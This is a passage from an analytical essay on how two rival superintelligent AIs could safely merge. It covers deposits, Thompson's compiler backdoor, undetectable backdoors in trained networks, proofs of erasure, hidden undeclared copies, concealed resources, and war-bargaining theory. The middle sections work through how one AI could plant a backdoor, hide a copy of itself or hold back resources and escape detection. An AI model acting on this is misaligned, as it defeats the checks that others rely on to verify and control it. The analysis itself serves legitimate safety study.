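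A penalty can also fail by arriving too late. Researchers have described attacks that make a victim miss its deadline by flooding Bitcoin with channel closures or keeping the victim from seeing new blocks. Kumar measured a similar deadline for parties that forward payments between channels. In 2023, when transaction fees were high, 18.2% of the transactions that reclaim a failed payment went through more than 40 blocks late. Even so, Kumar found only 38 payments since 2021 in which the forwarding party paid out without being paid. In each case, the information it needed to collect its money was already public, typically about ten hours before it lost the chance. These parties were most likely offline or failed to act, which two superintelligences watching each other would hopefully avoid.

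Longer delays give a victim more time but make honest parties wait longer for their coins. A party that closes a public channel alone waits a median of 1.7 days, and about 10% of channels have a delay of around two weeks.

### False accusations and threats

B cannot falsely accuse A in a Lightning channel, because the revocation key works only on an old transaction that A's side has published. In a merger, however, A could falsely claim that B has failed to hand over a factory or has kept a hidden stockpile.

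Suppose A falsely reports that B never transferred its resources, and the holder believes it with probability e. If the holder does, the deal is off and A has its 50 units plus B's deposit D. If the holder rejects the accusation, the merger goes ahead and A gets 60. A then expects

e(50 + D) + 60(1 − e)

which is more than 60 whenever D is above 10. This is the same threshold as for compensation, so any deposit large enough for B's failure to help A also makes it profitable for A to invent one. The obvious remedy is for an accuser to forfeit an equal deposit if the holder rejects its claim. If the merger is also off in that case, A expects 50 + D(2e − 1), and a false accusation doesn't pay as long as the holder is right at least half the time. That deters a self-interested A. A faulty A might still make false accusations, and B would then have to rely on the holder's judgment.

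If nobody can judge disputes, the two AIs could agree that any dispute destroys both deposits. A false accusation would then cost the accuser its own deposit, but an honest victim would also lose its deposit and get no compensation. The rule also allows blackmail. If each AI has posted 20 units, B can threaten to start a dispute unless A pays it 15. Carrying out the threat would cost B 20 units too, so the threat works best if A believes that B is obstinate.

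The same danger arises whenever money can move only with both signatures. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (2021) notes that if two parties lock their coins in a Lightning channel before signing the first closing transactions, one can hold the other's coins hostage, because neither can withdraw alone. The parties therefore exchange signatures on those transactions before locking their coins. Two AIs could similarly agree on what happens to each deposit before posting it, but something has to enforce that agreement when one of them objects.

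### Who holds the deposits when only two powers remain

A deposit needs a trusted third party to hold it. Dai asked in 2008 "who will act as the trusted third party" once only two blocs of AIs are left.

The simplest alternative is for each AI to hold the other's deposit. Suppose each gives the other a hostage worth 12 to its owner and v to its holder. If B refuses to complete the merger, each keeps what it holds, and both end up with 50 − 12 + v. If v is zero, as it was for John Marshall's son, both end up with 38. B then has a strong reason not to refuse, but if it refuses anyway, A is worse off than with no deal. If v is 12, both have 50 and the hostages have changed nothing. A gets more than 60 only if v is above 22, but then B does too, so B would be rewarded for refusing. Hostages of this kind can therefore deter B from refusing, but they can't compensate A for a refusal without giving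 B just as much.

If only B gives a hostage, A can be compensated, but A could also keep the hostage and walk away, and would gain by doing so if the hostage were worth more than 10 to A. Raub, following Williamson, calls this the risk of expropriation and suggests reciprocal hostages as the remedy. With equal hostages and only two parties, this remedy brings back the problem in the previous paragraph.

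Two AIs that dominate the world could not rely on Bitcoin to hold their deposits, because its record is secure only if no attacker has about as much computing power as all other participants combined. One of the two AIs might have that much, and could then reverse the payment of its own deposit. A bank, a government or a weaker AI could hold the deposits as long as neither AI could seize or corrupt the holder. That might be realistic while the two AIs still depend on others, but not in the situation Dai described.

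The remaining option is for the joint successor to hold the deposits. A already has to trust it with 50 units, so this requires little additional trust. Suppose each AI first transfers 12 units as a deposit, and the successor returns a deposit if the other side doesn't make one. Once both deposits are in, each AI transfers its remaining 38 units. If A does and B doesn't, the successor uses A's 50 units and B's deposit for A's goals. A gets 62, more than the completed deal would have given it, and B is left with 38. If B refuses to make a deposit, each AI still has 50.

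However, the successor can pay out a deposit only if it survives. If B can attack while A's defences are switched off, a deposit of more than 30 deters B only if the attack could not also capture or destroy the machine that holds the deposit. With no third power to protect it, that machine would need its own defences, already working before A switched off its system.

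## Checking the jointly built AI and finding what was held back

By this stage, the joint successor holds both AIs' resources and deposits and decides whether each AI has kept its word. A merger is therefore only as safe as A's checks on the successor. Dai expected these checks to be much easier than verifying an existing AI, because the two AIs can make them while they build the successor.

A has to find out which program the successor runs and what that program will do. Watching the construction makes it much easier to identify the program, because A sees it go into the machine and doesn't have to rely on a report from hardware in B's building. Watching helps less with predicting what the program will do, because a successor with the knowledge and resources of two AIs is likely to be too complex for either of them to understand fully. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* started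 from this difficulty.

The two AIs have four things to check:

| What they check | What could be wrong | How building it together helps |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The text gives B's goals more weight than agreed, or has a loose definition of a completed transfer | Both AIs write the text and can read every line |
| Tools | The software that translates the text into a program adds a flaw | Each AI can repeat the translation with its own tools |
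| Hardware | The chips don't do what their design says | Both AIs can watch the factory or make chips themselves |
| Finished system | A trained network reacts to certain inputs in a way only B knows about | Both AIs can control how the training is done |

### Whether there are two utility functions to combine

The specification has to state what the successor will pursue. In Dai's proposal, this is a weighted average of two utility functions. In a later online discussion, a critic objected that an AI may have no utility function that anyone can write down. Even if the AI behaves as though it maximises one, the function may be buried in a neural network.

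Dai replied that the AIs could do this without a formula, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their values and building a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs. He thought they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of it to isolate, he expected AIs with separable values to outcompete it because they could merge.

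That last argument is a forecast about competition among many AIs, and it doesn't help two AIs whose values are already entangled when they meet. Another participant doubted that cooperation always gives a competitive advantage, since an agent does better if it gets the benefits without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, which the merger is supposed to provide.

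Dai's solution also makes the successor harder to check. If B's values are a network with billions of weights, A has to accept a part of the successor that it can't read. B usually has no reason to submit values it doesn't hold, because the successor would then pursue something B doesn't want. But B could gain by submitting a network that outputs an enormous value in some rare situation that B can bring about. Limiting the network's output would reduce the damage, but A still couldn't read the network.

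### Tools that add a flaw of their own

Suppose the two AIs agree on a specification and on source code that carries it out. A compiler, which is itself a program, then has to translate the source code into instructions that a machine can run. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so the old version of a compiler produces the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award, explained how someone could use this to hide a flaw:

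1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and mistranslates it. The resulting program accepts the correct password, but also one that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both changes whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source code.

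The source code of both programs is now clean, yet every new version of the compiler still contains the flaw. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick works at lower levels, down to processor microcode, where it is even harder to detect.

Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion would rule out any joint project. But two rivals have an advantage over an ordinary user, because each has tools that the other didn't make. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation sets out a countermeasure that the AIs could adapt. They agree on the source code of a compiler. A translates it with its own old compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. B does the same with its own tools. The compilers from the first round may differ, but they should behave identically, so the second round should produce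 two identical files. If B's old compiler inserts a flaw, the files won't match unless A's old compiler inserts the same one.

This test works only if nobody has tampered with A's own tools, and B may have done so earlier. It also can't find a mistake that both AIs overlooked when they read the source code.

Chips are harder to compare than files. The AIs could each make a set of chips from the same design, run the successor on both sets, and stop it if the results differ. But either AI could stop the successor by making its own chips misbehave. The mismatch wouldn't show which AI was responsible, so nobody would know which one should forfeit its deposit.

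### Backdoors in trained networks

If the successor contains a neural network, much of its behaviour depends on its trained weights, which don't appear in the source code. Whoever trains the network could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The network passes all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly so that the network approves it.

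They prove that such backdoors can be undetectable in two senses. One construction works for any model. The trainer adds a component that takes over the output whenever an input contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who can read the whole model might notice the component that checks signatures.

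The other construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the numbers that are supposed to be random. To detect this, an observer would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could survive further training.

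A superintelligence might know better algorithms than cryptographers do, but even that would not always be enough. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds against observers with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.
- The first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
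- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

An observer trying to tell this kind of backdoored network from an honest one can beat guessing only by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(m/n).

This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the network treats almost identically. In a merger, B might use it to make a false record of a transfer look genuine to the successor. An observer with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by trying every possibility, but this would not prove B had cheated, because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too. Finding them efficiently without the backdoor would require breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues report that for one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides.

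They tried their backdoor on a small network for pictures of clothing. The network's first layer compresses 784 numbers into 256, and they have not yet worked out how detectable the backdoor is at specific sizes like this one.

Less is known about the large networks that a successor would probably use. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), researchers have extended the 2022 work to arbitrary networks, including language models, but only with a method of scrambling programs that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks. Defences that examine the weights failed to stop it in experiments, but the paper doesn't prove that every such defence must fail. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. A therefore has no reliable way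 to find B's backdoor, though it can't assume that finding it would be impossible.

### Preventing a backdoor and removing one

Dai's claim is strongest on prevention. The 2022 and 2026 papers prove that some backdoors can survive a full inspection, but these all require the trainer to control the random numbers. The 2022 paper suggests that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate these numbers together. At a jointly monitored site, A and B could combine sealed random numbers of their own, much as in the lottery described earlier. B could still quit after seeing the result, but this would only let it reject a set of numbers, not choose one. A can't do anything similar with a network that B trained alone.

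A must also know that B followed the agreed training procedure. Both AIs could run the whole training themselves and compare the results, which doubles the computation. One AI could instead train the network and prove that it did so correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues say this takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also note that such proofs suit cases where one party only supplies computing power. If B also supplies the expertise and designs the procedure, A can verify that B followed the procedure and still not know whether the procedure is safe.

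Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add 40 and 25, you pick a random number, such as 17, and use the program to calculate 40 + 17 = 57, 25 − 17 = 8 and 57 + 8 = 65. All three calculations are correct at least 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with other random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who knows that you want to add 40 and 25 still doesn't know which calculations you will ask for.

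Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning models, even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the correct answers must follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Nobody has reason to think that the best way to serve two AIs' combined goals follows such a pattern.

Simpler remedies are less reliable. Further training may not help, because the 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will alter the inputs.

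### When one builder is more capable

The cryptographic results show that planting a flaw can be far easier than finding one, even for equally capable AIs. If B is much more capable than A, it may not need cryptography, because it could propose a design with an ordinary weakness that A would never notice.

A can respond by refusing any design that it can't check. Suppose the design B prefers would give each AI 60 units, and a simpler one that A can check would give each of them 54. Let r be the probability that B's design contains a hidden flaw that would cost A everything. A expects 60 × (1 − r) from B's design, so it does better with the simpler one whenever r is above 10%. B should accept the simpler design if A insists, because 54 is more than the 50 it would get without a deal. With the simpler design, the two AIs lose 12 of the 20 units of surplus they would gain from B's design if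 it had no flaw.

B's greater ability can also help A, since B could design a more capable successor and formally prove that it meets the specification, and A can check the proof. For now, this would work only for some parts of a successor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge existing formal verification methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

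A compromise is to let a simple, verified program control the resources while a large network only advises it. The program could refuse to spend more than the agreed share on either AI's goals, whatever the network recommended. Bad advice from a flawed network could still waste A's share, but it could not transfer that share to B.

A simpler successor is also easier to outwit. This may not matter if both original AIs really shut down, but a hidden copy of B would be more capable than the successor that is supposed to restrain it.

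### Copies that nobody declared

In the final step of the merger, both original AIs shut down. In the discussion about utility functions, the critic also pointed out that people can't easily hide from a government because they have bodies, whereas software can copy itself anywhere. An AI with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

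A checker can prove that one particular machine has deleted its contents. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed such a proof of erasure in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. The checker sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, then asks for them back. Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that returns them all has no room for its old contents. A device that kept just 100 bits of its old contents would have to guess 100 bits of the answer, and its chance of guessing correctly would be less than one in 10^30.

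The checker has to know how much memory the device has and make sure no other machine is helping it. If an AI runs on many machines, the checker must test them all at once, or the AI could move its contents from one to another.

Even a perfect proof of erasure doesn't show that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a test of the original machine can't reveal whether B copied itself the day before. To rule out a copy, A would have to search every place where B could have stored one.

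A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a drive. So in most cases, the copy is only as dangerous as the resources B has kept for it. But if the copy contains information about a backdoor in the successor, it may be dangerous with only enough computing power to send one message.

### How much B can hide before hiding pays

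In the merger, each AI contributes 50 units and gets 60 back. Suppose the successor turns every unit it receives into 1.2 units and divides the total equally between the two AIs' goals. If B secretly keeps H units, the payoffs are

B: 0.6 × (100 − H) + H = 60 + 0.4H

A: 0.6 × (100 − H) = 60 − 0.6H

If nobody ever finds the hidden units, B gains by hiding even one. A still does better by merging than by refusing as long as H is below 16.7, which is a third of B's resources.

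Now suppose each AI has made a deposit of 12 units with the successor, as described earlier. If the successor finds B's hidden units, it adds them to the common stock and moves B's deposit to A's goals. B then ends up with 48, which is 12 less than if it had been honest. With q as the probability that the successor finds the units, hiding pays if

0.4H × (1 − q) > 12q

which means that H must be greater than 30q / (1 − q).

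| Chance that the successor finds the hidden units | Hiding pays if B can hide more than | Share of B's 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 units | 3% |
| 10% | 3.3 units | 7% |
| 20% | 7.5 units | 15% |
| 40% | 20 units | 40% |

Above 56%, hiding never pays, because B has only 38 units left after making its deposit.

The table assumes that a large stock is no easier to find than a small one. If the successor has a separate chance of finding each hidden unit, and finding one exposes the rest, B never gains by hiding any once that chance is above about 3.3%. Below that, B gains by hiding at least a little.

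The successor can also keep searching after both original AIs have shut down. A 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to 40% over ten years, which means B must hide 40% of its resources instead of 3%. The threat is weaker if the successor has spent most of its resources before it finds the hidden units, because it then has less to take away from B's goals.

All these figures assume that B cares about the expected number of units and not about control. If B wanted to take over the successor, it might accept a loss on average for a small chance of success.

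The two AIs could also inspect each other before the merger. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rivals develop inspection tools together, one of them could insert a backdoor that lets it pretend to comply. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. The two AIs could do the same if outsiders were able to find such flaws.

Inspectors may also learn more than they need to. Someone who counts the chips in a data centre can see how the owner protects it. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, limits this problem by allowing only approved sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Two AIs could agree on similar limits, but stricter limits would make it easier to hide something.

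## Hidden strength and shifting power

Even if two AIs could inspect each other perfectly while building the joint successor, they would still have to agree on each side's share, which depends on what each could get by fighting. The defender of the merger in the 2017 thread expected this to be manageable, arguing that war wastes resources and happens only when two agents disagree about who would win, in which case at least one of them is wrong. On this view, sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely result, divide the resources in that proportion, and never fight.

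Another commenter answered with a theory of wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when a settlement would spare them the losses of war. He agrees with the defender that some settlements are better for both sides than fighting, but he finds two reasons why fully rational parties may fail to reach one.

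### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B.

Now consider a deal that gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means that x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any deal in the range

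p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything. If each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.1, both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight.

Fearon's derivation assumes that the parties can divide the resources finely and don't enjoy gambling. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a deal better than war exists even without these assumptions. As in the territorial dispute described earlier, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. This also works for something indivisible, such as a throne.

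### An offer to an opponent of unknown strength

The first obstacle is private information, facts about strength, costs or aims that only one party knows. Suppose a war would cost each side 0.1, and B would win it with probability 0.3 if B is weak and 0.7 if B is strong. Only B knows which it is. War is worth 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 to a strong one. A makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

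| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 |
| 0.2 | B accepts, A keeps 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.2 |

Let q be the probability that B is weak. The low offer is worth 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q to A, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is above one third. If q is one half, A expects 0.5 from the low offer, so it makes that offer, and half the time this leads to a war that wastes 0.2.

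A learns nothing if B simply announces how strong it is, because a weak B gains 0.4 if A believes that it is strong, and so would make the same claim as a strong B. Fearon proves for a general version of the game that, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. He finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914, when Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders.

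A costly signal can be more convincing than words if a weaker party would hesitate to send it. A weak state would hesitate to mobilise its army partly because doing so creates a real danger of war. A strong state may therefore deliberately risk war to show its strength.

A needs evidence of B's strength. Proof that B is rational would not change A's offer, because A's calculation already assumes a perfectly rational B, which accepts 0.2 if it is weak and fights if it is strong. In the standoff between possibly obstinate bargainers, by contrast, the doubt was about rationality.

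The example also shows that war can happen when neither side is mistaken. If half of all opponents like B are weak, A is right to put the chance that B is weak at one half. Fearon shows that war is possible even if both sides agree on who would win, because A may not know how much B minds the losses of war. This may be a greater problem for AIs than for states, since an AI's goals could be much less familiar to its opponent than a state's would be.

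Private information doesn't make war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, the same low offer leads to peace if B is weak and war if B is strong.

### The limits of a better procedure

A might choose differently under different bargaining rules, so we can look for rules that always prevent war. Suppose a protocol guarantees peace and relies only on what B says about itself. B's share can't depend on its answer, because a weak B and a strong B would both give whichever answer got it the larger share. A strong B won't accept less than 0.6, so every B gets at least 0.6, leaving A at most 0.4.

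A could also refuse the protocol and fight. It expects 0.6 from a war against a weak B and 0.2 from a war against a strong one, or 0.2 + 0.4q on average. If q is above one half, this is more than 0.4, so A would rather fight than join, and no protocol of this kind can guarantee peace, however intelligent its designer.

For trade, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove a famous general result. A seller owns one indivisible object, and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but has only a range of possible values for the other. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

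- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each party does what is best for itself, given what it expects the other to do.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, once it knows its own value.
- No outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both parties for their true values in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original game, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to show that no procedure with honest reports works.

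When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. A simple game achieves this result. Both parties name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. In this game, 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but only 16% of the total possible gain is lost, because the missed trades are the less valuable ones. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which is as much as all those trades are worth.

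For two AIs designing a protocol, the theorem means that better rules for making and answering offers can't remove the problem, so the AIs have to change the situation until one of the assumptions no longer holds. They could agree on a procedure before either knows its own strength, because efficient procedures exist if a party can't back out after learning that it should expect to lose. Efficient trade is also possible for some sets of possible values. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. But even a small chance of every value in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

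Some other exceptions come from economics. The theorem assumes that money is worth the same to a party whether or not it gets the object. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. They also describe earlier work in which trade becomes almost efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, or in which a third party without private information covers the difference. Those earlier results don't apply to two AIs that dominate the world, because there is no large group of other traders and no third party.

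The most promising change is to replace reports with evidence. The theorem applies when a party can claim any value it likes, but a strong B may be able to demonstrate its strength in a way a weak B can't.

### Paying for a demonstration

The defender in the 2017 thread proposed a remedy of this kind. A commits to giving B a larger share once B shows that it has a hidden advantage. For example, A could let B watch as it builds a successor that visibly contains this promise.

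In the war example, A could promise 0.65 to a B that demonstrates its strength and offer 0.2 to a B that does not. A strong B gets 0.65 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and a weak B accepts 0.2. If q is one half, A expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575, which is more than it expects from either of its original offers, and there is no war.

A has to make its promise before B reveals its strength, because some advantages disappear when the other side learns of them. Suppose B's strength is a secret plan, and its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 once A knows the plan. War is then worth only 0.4 to B. Without a promise, A would offer 0.4, so B would do better to keep the plan secret and fight.

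Japan faced this difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

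If the two AIs can read each other's programs, B could make its program reveal the secret plan only if A's program contains a binding promise to give B the larger share and not to exploit what it learns. An A that refused to make the promise would learn nothing about the plan, so this might make peace possible where B would otherwise keep its secret and fight.

A commenter in the 2017 thread pointed out that A may give away its own secrets if it has to show its successor's source code to make the promise believable. The commenter concluded that the two AIs would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, and so would have to build a merged superintelligence before they could start bargaining. A smaller arbiter might be enough in some cases. The two AIs could build a simple machine at the monitored site that examines B's evidence, reports only whether B passes, and then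 erases what it has seen. The machine would have to be able to judge the evidence, which is difficult if B's advantage is a scientific discovery that only B understands.

Even asking for such a test reveals to A that B has a hidden advantage, which A can prepare for if the deal collapses. Another, harder objection from the thread is that B's advantage might be a way to cheat on commitments. B would then have to give up that advantage to prove it exists, and A couldn't rely on the commitments that were supposed to make disclosure safe.

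Being able to prove its strength may also hurt B. Suppose q is one quarter. Without any evidence, A makes the safe offer and every B gets 0.6. If a strong B can prove its strength, A treats silence as a sign of weakness and offers a silent B only 0.2. A strong B gets 0.65, so the average across both kinds falls to about 0.54. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that a party that can disclose hard evidence may end up worse off, in some equilibria, than one that can't.

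The party that receives the information can lose too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a defender who can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without further information it declines. The attacker's best reply leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true state, the defender does better to guess. But the attacker expects this and switches to an attack that leaves the defender with only 2. The defender would gain by committing in advance not to use the information. Two bargaining AIs might therefore both prefer to keep certain facts out of their inspections for reasons other than secrecy.

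### A contest in place of the war

The defender also proposed that the two AIs fight in 1% of the universe, or simulate the war, and bind themselves to accept the result for the whole universe. Neither would have to explain any secrets.

If the contest is accurate, A doesn't need to know B's strength beforehand. A strong B wins with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.3, as in the real war, but each side saves the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. If A can dictate terms, it can also demand almost 0.1 from B for taking part. If q is one half, A then expects about 0.6, compared with 0.5 from the risky offer.

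An accurate simulation needs a true description of both sides' forces, and each AI would gain by exaggerating its own, so the AIs would need the same inspections and demonstrations as before. A small real war avoids this by testing the forces directly, but its outcome may not predict the outcome of a large one. B could send only its best machines to the trial. Or, if B's strength lay in a surprise that works only once, B would have to use it in a contest over 1% of the resources and then trust A to hand over the other 99%.

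The commenter who brought up Fearon had a broader doubt. If two AIs know so little about each other that they sometimes fight instead of bargaining, they may also fight instead of committing to exchange information. Neither side in the thread had a model that could settle this.

### A die that only one side obeys

A contest is useful only if the loser accepts the result. This is Fearon's second obstacle, the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer today fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. It can occur even when neither side has secrets.

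Dai gave an example in the later discussion about utility functions. Suppose both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers, and save $1 trillion each. But if A loses the roll and nobody enforces the agreement, A can attack anyway. The probability that A takes over B rises to

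0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

To see what this does to the deal, suppose B's territory is worth $20 trillion to both sides.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | $17 trillion | $1 trillion |
| A die that both obey | $18 trillion | $2 trillion |
| A die that only B obeys | $19.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

Both sides would rather roll an honest die than fight a war. But A won't obey the die if it loses, so B would rather fight and refuses to roll, even though the two sides agree completely about the odds. Dai also considered letting A take over B with certainty and pay compensation for the one-in-ten chance that A would have lost the war, but A could take the compensation back once it controlled B.

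Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The merger could keep the loser from fighting after the die roll, since the successor would roll only after both AIs had handed over their forces. But the AIs still have to reach that point without fighting.

A large advantage to striking first can stop them. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose war costs each AI 0.1, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so no division of resources worth 1 can satisfy both. In general, if A wins with probability p_f when it attacks first and p_s when B does, no peaceful division is stable once

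p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Repetition doesn't help, because the victim of the first attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this extreme, and thinks they more commonly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of stable deals.

Language models have tended to fight early in a similar setting. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each side's efforts to be secure can threaten the other. In the games that ended in war, peace had lasted an average of 0.02 periods in the basic version and 0.03 when the agents could communicate, so communication hardly delayed the wars that did happen. The average rose to 0.5 periods in games with more than two powers, and to 1.7 when the game had a finite length. Because the models were playing a simple game, these results are little evidence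 about AIs that can inspect each other or bind themselves.

### Power that shifts before the deal is done

A commitment problem can also arise because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the disputed resources produce 1 unit per period, and each period of delay cuts a payoff's value by 10%. The whole stream is then worth 10 today. War destroys a fifth of it, so the winner gets 8. A would win a war now with probability 0.3, but a war in any later period with probability 0.7.

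B expects 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from attacking now. If B waits, it can get at most the whole unit this period. After that, A can secure 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 4.4, which is worth 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.96 = 4.96 to B, so B attacks.

Both sides would do better if A could bind itself to giving B 60% forever. B would get 6 instead of 5.6, and A would get 4 instead of the 2.4 it expects from the war. But once A is strong, it will want more than 40%, and B knows this. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

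Powell finds a single condition behind several problems of this kind. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each secure by fighting at time t, V the value of the whole stream, and δ the value today of a unit received one period later. If A is the side growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side (2.64 in the example) measures how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side (2 in the example) is the surplus from avoiding war now. The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in four equal steps, one per period, A could credibly offer B up to about 6.3, and B would have no reason to attack.

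An AI that rapidly improves itself or gains control of new computers could grow stronger much faster than a state usually does. A quick merger is one remedy, because the successor can lock in each side's share before the balance of power changes. The rising AI could also limit its own growth or give the other AI part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes allowed each other compensating territorial gains, which reduced the incentive to attack a state that was getting stronger. But a commenter in the 2017 thread warned that a weaker side may drag out the negotiations while it gains power. If the stronger side suspects this, even an honest delay could provoke an attack.

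The merger also shifts power, because many of the resources that change hands are sources of military strength. Powell reports an earlier result of Fearon's that if each concession changes the odds of war only slightly, the side losing ground keeps conceding rather than fight. But a single concession that changes the odds sharply, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the value, the odds must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. If d is one fifth, that is 25 percentage points. Two AIs could use such a figure to decide how small to make each step of a transfer, in addition to limiting how exposed each side is while its defences change hands.

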